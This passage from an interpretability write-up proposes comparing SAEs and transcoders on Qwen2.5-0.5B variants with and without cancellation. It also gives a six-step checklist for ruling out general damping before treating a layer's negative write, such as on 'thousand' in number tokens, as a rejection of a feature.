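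One direct test is to train an SAE on an MLP's output and a transcoder on the same MLP, with equal dictionary sizes and sparsity. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with and without cancellation, would suit this test. If transcoders do better because they can represent cancellation, their advantage should shrink in the version without it. Adding a linear connection from the transcoder's input to its output would absorb most of the general damping. Features that still wrote in the opposite direction to the one they read would be better candidates for rejection.

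### Before calling a negative write a rejection

Dam and Gopalakrishnan recommend accounting for the general damping before interpreting a correction as content. A researcher who finds a layer writing against a feature could do this in the following order, from the cheapest check to the most demanding:

1. Leave out the first token, the outlier dimensions and the component that the layer writes at every token.
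2. Remove the feature from the layer's input. If the negative write remains, the layer is responding to something else.
3. Compare the damping with that of random directions and of the same earlier layer's writes at other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, damping "thousand" by 30% would be ordinary.
4. Measure what is left along the feature's original direction, instead of looking for the feature in the next layer's dictionary.
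5. Compare the same feature in contexts where it is right and where it is wrong, such as "thousand" in "808,202" and in "1,808,202".
6. Put back what the layer subtracted, run the rest of the model and check whether the prediction gets worse, rather than relying on direct logit attribution.
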